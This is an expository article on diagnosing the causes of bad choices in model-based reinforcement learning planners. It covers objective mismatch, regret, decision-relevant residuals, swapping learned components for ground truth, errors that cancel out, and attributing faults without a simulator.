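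In the grid, the researchers knew which variables mattered. They also tried to estimate this from data by fitting a value function to a learned model and measuring how much each variable changed the function's output. The estimates put 39% to 42% of the weight on irrelevant variables, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error did.

Including an irrelevant variable can spoil the measure. Adding the color to the list for the original task weakened the correlation across the 48 noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant variables made no difference, but only because the noise affected all six equally.

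### Objective mismatch

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) had already named the general problem, which is that models are trained to predict accurately, but agents need models that lead to high rewards. The researchers compared accuracy and reward for 1,000 models of Cart Pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Agents with more accurate models tended to earn more reward when the researchers measured accuracy on an expert's data, but this trend disappeared when the test data covered the whole range of states.

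Lambert and colleagues then changed the last layer of one Cart Pole model, about 1% of its parameters, to make the agent do worse without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while accuracy on the test data improved slightly. This shows that an accurate model can lead to bad plans. But they searched for such a model deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. A later survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), calls the relationship between model accuracy and performance highly nuanced and cites evidence that further gains in accuracy improve performance less and less.

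### Regret, and errors that leave the choice unchanged

*Regret*, the value lost by a decision, is the difference between the true value of the best action and that of the chosen action â:

$$\text{regret}(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\hat a)$$

Q*(s,a) is the true value of taking action *a* in state *s* and playing optimally afterward. In the example tree, choosing B instead of A has a regret of Q*(s,A) − Q*(s,B) = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, whichever fault caused the choice. An error causes no regret at that decision if the agent still chooses A.

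Adding the same constant to every score never changes the choice, and neither does multiplying every score by the same positive number. In the table below, the agent picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Model X has by far the larger errors, but the agent still chooses correctly with it because each prediction is twice the true cost plus 10.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Chosen plan | Regret |
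|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Model X | 12 | 14 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Model Y | 1.8 | 1.6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Errors smaller than half the gap between the best two actions are also harmless. In the example tree, the gap is 0.3. The error in a minimax value is never larger than the largest leaf error, so leaf errors below 0.15 cannot make the agent play B. Larger errors may also be harmless, depending on where they occur in the tree.

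Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues combine these two conditions in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026). They shift and rescale the predicted costs to fit the true costs as closely as possible. The largest remaining error is the *decision-relevant residual*. The chosen plan's true cost exceeds the lowest true cost by at most twice this residual, so the choice is correct if the two lowest true costs differ by more than that.

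A test of this idea had every model choose from the same 128 candidate plans for each state, and all the plans were executed in a simulator. Differences between choices came from the models, not the search. Further training reduced the prediction error of two models by 23% each. On a block-pushing task, this closed 57% of the gap between the model's choices and those based on true outcomes, and the residual fell by 19%. On a cube-moving task, it closed 8% of the gap, and the residual fell by 3%.

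Across 18 combinations of model, task and training method, improvement in the choices correlated at 0.82 with the reduction in the residual and at 0.61 with the reduction in squared error. Prediction error was a much better guide here than in the grid, where the researchers had deliberately placed large errors in irrelevant variables.

An error shared by all predicted states can change which plan the agent chooses, unlike an error shared by all scores. Suppose the goal is at 0, plan 1 really ends at 1, and plan 2 really ends at −2, so plan 1 ends closer to it. If the model places every outcome 2 units too far to the right, it predicts 3 and 0, and the agent chooses plan 2.

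In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the state error shared by all candidate plans and the state error that differed between them, using four types of model on four tasks. The shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the error that differed between plans produced better choices than correcting only the shared error. In a separate test of another model, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks. Developers therefore cannot tell which error to repair by comparing their sizes.

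### Tracing a bad choice

Suppose the agent has played B, the opponent has replied with b2, and the agent is now in a position worth 0.3. To find the cause, an investigator needs the saved search tree and a copy of the real environment that can start from any state.

1. **Find the line behind the score.** Follow the tree from B to the leaf that gave B its value. In the example this leaf is the state after b2, with a score of 0.8, or the state after b1, with a score of 0.9, if b2 is missing.
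2. **Inspect the predicted state.** Play the same actions in the real environment and compare the results. Written rules and hallucination detectors can replace this comparison only for some impossible states.
3. **Score the true state.** Give the value function the real state after b2. If it returns 0.3, the bad score came from the prediction. If it returns 0.8, the value function is wrong about the real position.
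4. **Restore pruned actions.** Search again with every reply included, or at least with the replies that opponents have actually played.
5. **Replace each learned part with the truth.** Change one part at a time and repeat the whole search with the same random numbers. Steps 2 and 3 find errors, but this step shows whether an error changed the choice.
6. **Vary the search budget.** Repeat the search with fewer and with more simulations, and at different depths.

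The next table applies three of these changes to the four faults. The agent switches to A wherever B's value falls below 0.6.

| Change to the search | B's value, transition fault | B's value, value function fault | B's value, ranking fault | B's value, rollout fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| True state after every action | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| True value at every leaf | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
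| Every reply included | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Using true leaf values does not repair the transition fault, because the wrongly predicted state really would be worth 0.8. It does repair both the value function fault and the rollout fault. If an agent evaluates leaves with only a value function or only rollouts, this repair is enough to identify the faulty component. In an agent that uses both, as AlphaGo did, the investigator would correct one at a time to find which is at fault.

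Changing the search budget also helps locate the error. As in the earlier examples, more search can correct biased rollouts, a low-ranked reply, or a value error confined to one state, but not a deleted reply or a value error that later states share. It may not correct a wrongly predicted state, because the search continues from the wrong position. If every learned component passes its test and the choice still changes with the budget, the search itself is the cause.

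### Replacing parts in a real planner

*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) makes such replacements in a small agent that pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. A learned policy proposes a plan of 12 actions, the search adds variations, and a fixed formula scores the predicted outcomes. The transition model supplies the imagined states in which the policy proposes its later actions, and it also predicts the outcomes that the formula scores.

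Using 15 trained agents, Pandya replaced the learned model with the exact simulator for scoring, for proposals, and then for both. Scoring with exact outcomes increased the block's coverage of the target by 12.2 percentage points. Using exact states only for the proposals produced no detectable gain.

The errors the paper attributes to "scoring" came from the predicted states, because the scoring formula itself was exact. Improving this agent's scoring therefore means improving its transition model. Even with the exact simulator, coverage was 89.9% when each search started from a new proposal but only 49.4% when it started from the previous plan, so that difference comes from the search method.

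Correcting one part at a time can miss an error caused by two faulty parts, so it is important to test combinations of corrections. Suppose the ranker drops b2, and the value function would also score the state after b2 at 0.8. Restoring b2 lowers B's estimate only from 0.9 to 0.8. Correcting the value function leaves it at 0.9, because b2 is still missing. Neither correction alone changes the choice, but both together lower B's estimate to 0.3. With four learned parts, a full test has 16 combinations.

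### Two rules for assigning the fault

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigns a failure to the earliest stage where something relevant to safety went wrong. The stages, in order, are data, the agent's internal state, prediction, planning, action and feedback. If too few examples of an action led to a wrong prediction and then to a bad plan, the failure belongs to the data. It belongs to planning if the prediction was right but the planner ignored a known risk.

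The alternative is to blame the part whose correction repairs the choice. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, give a formal version of this repair rule for the transition model. They keep the planner fixed and replace only the model with the truth:

$$\underbrace{J^* - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{total loss}} = \underbrace{\left[J^* - J(\pi^\circ)\right]}_{\text{planner}} + \underbrace{\left[J(\pi^\circ) - J(\hat\pi)\right]}_{\text{model}}$$

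J* is the best achievable result, J(π̂) is the agent's result with the learned model, and J(π°) is its result with the exact model. The planner includes everything except the model, so the value function is part of it. If the transition model caused the agent to choose B, the agent chooses A with the exact model, and the model accounts for the whole loss of 0.3. If the value function caused it, the agent still chooses B with the exact model, and the planner accounts for the whole loss.

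The two rules often agree, but they can come apart in three ways:

- **An early error may be harmless.** Suppose the model predicts the wrong color after b2, and the value function scores the position at 0.8 whatever the color. The color was the first thing to go wrong, but only correcting the value function changes the choice. *Towards Safe World Models* avoids blaming the color by counting only relevant errors. To know which errors are relevant, however, an investigator must find out what would have changed the decision, which is the repair rule's test.
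- **The cause may lie outside the agent's parts.** If the model mispredicts b2 because the training data contain too few examples of it, replacing the model's prediction repairs the choice but does not explain the error. The earliest-stage rule leads back to the data.
- **Several repairs may work.** When the search reaches an impossible state, the agent could predict the real state instead, or a detector could reject the prediction and request another. The repair rule then gives more than one answer.

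The repair rule better identifies what caused a particular choice, because it rests on an experiment and not just on the order of events. The earliest-stage rule is more useful afterward, for finding out why the faulty component was wrong.

Sometimes neither rule identifies a single faulty component. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) discusses a system that described a picture as "A blender sitting on top of a cake". Its object detector detected a blender that was not there, its language component wrote an implausible sentence, and no component compensated for the others' mistakes.

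### When two errors cancel

Correcting a faulty part can also turn a good choice into a bad one. Suppose the real position after b2 contains a feature that makes the value function score it at 0.8 instead of 0.3. The transition model leaves this feature out. The position it predicts would really be worth 0.3, and the value function scores it correctly. If ŝ is the predicted state, *s* the real one, V̂ the learned value function and V* the true value, the error in b2's score has two parts:

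$$\hat V(\hat s) - V^*(s) = \underbrace{\left[\hat V(\hat s) - \hat V(s)\right]}_{0.3 - 0.8 = -0.5} + \underbrace{\left[\hat V(s) - V^*(s)\right]}_{0.8 - 0.3 = +0.5} = 0$$

| Transition model | Value function | Score of b2 | Action | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.3 | A | 0 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.8 | B | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.3 | A | 0 |
| Correct | Correct | 0.3 | A | 0 |

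Repairing only the transition model makes the agent lose 0.3. In the formula from Zhu and colleagues, the planner's share of this loss is +0.3 and the model's share is −0.3, because the model's error had prevented the bad value function from causing the loss. The repair is worth making only if the developer also repairs the value function.

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) describes an example from the Shooter game. The transition model predicted each pixel from too small a part of the screen, so it drew explosions incorrectly when a bullet hit a target. A "perfect" reward function gave points only for correctly drawn explosions, so many imagined hits earned no points and planning failed. An agent using a reward function trained to match the model's flawed images with the rewards in the real game performed about as well as one planning with a perfect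 model.

A developer should measure regret again after each repair, and on many positions, because errors that cancel in one position may add up in another.

### Without a simulator or readable states

Records of an agent's ordinary behavior may not be enough to find the fault. Suppose an agent's planner can consider actions A and B but not C. The agent always plays B and earns 0.3, although another action would earn 0.6.

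| Possible world | True value of A | True value of C | Choice with an exact model | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | A | Model |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | B | Planner |

The records are identical in both worlds because the agent never tries A or C. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can do better than guess between the two explanations from such records, however many episodes they cover. On 400 constructed pairs of this kind, attribution from records alone was right 50.25% of the time. Targeted tests of the missing action raised this to 100%.

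When such tests are too expensive or dangerous, good records can still narrow down the causes. *Towards Safe World Models* lists what a complete attribution requires: the observations, the agent's estimates of the state, the alternatives it predicted, the actions it selected and executed, and the feedback. When these records don't identify the fault, the paper leaves it unresolved or names several candidates.

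Unreadable internal states like MuZero's, also called latent states, cause a different difficulty. But an investigator can still observe the real outcome, convert it into a latent state with the agent's own encoder, and compare its score with the predicted one. Min and colleagues did this for 300 candidate plans from each starting point, using a simulator to obtain the outcomes. The table shows the rank correlation between one model's scores and the plans' actual errors:

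| Task | Scores of predicted outcomes | Scores of encoded real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a two-joint arm | 0.464 | 0.975 |
| Pushing a block | 0.193 | 0.631 |
| Moving a cube | Near 0 | Near 0 |

On the arm task, the scores were good when the agent was given real outcomes instead of predicted ones, so prediction was the main fault. On the cube task, the rankings were useless even with real outcomes, which suggests a fault in the latent states or in how the agent measures distance to the goal.

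Lu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the cube. In every combination of model and task they examined before further training, including this one, the planner would have avoided most of its bad choices if it had been given the true outcomes. They judged only the best-scoring plan, while Min and colleagues judged the ranking of all plans and the quality of the top 30. A score may rank one good plan first but order the rest badly, which could explain the disagreement.

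A robot in the real world usually cannot return to the same starting point and try 300 plans, so it can make the comparison only for the action it took. The same limited test would work for MuZero. If the predicted position after b2 scored 0.8 and the score drops to 0.3 when MuZero encodes the real position, the prediction is suspect. If the score stays at 0.8 but such games usually end in defeat, the value function or the encoding is at fault. One game is not enough, because chance can also cause a drop or a defeat.

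An investigator can read the actions in the tree even when the states are unreadable. So, without a simulator, they can check whether the search ever tried b2, force it to try b2, and vary the number of simulations.

When no ground truth is available, people can sometimes supply the correct output. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes a method for an image-captioning system in which people correct one component's output and the rest of the system runs on the corrected version. The change in the final caption shows how much that component's mistakes matter. The method would suit a planner whose predictions people can read, but nobody can correct a latent state by hand.

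Another option is to compare several separately trained models. Lu and colleagues averaged the standardized scores of three models, with a penalty for disagreement, and got better choices than from a single model in 12 of 18 combinations. In full runs of the block-pushing task with one model type, success rose from 89.6% to 92.0%. The improvement suggests that some errors were specific to individual models, but this method would not remove errors that all the models share.
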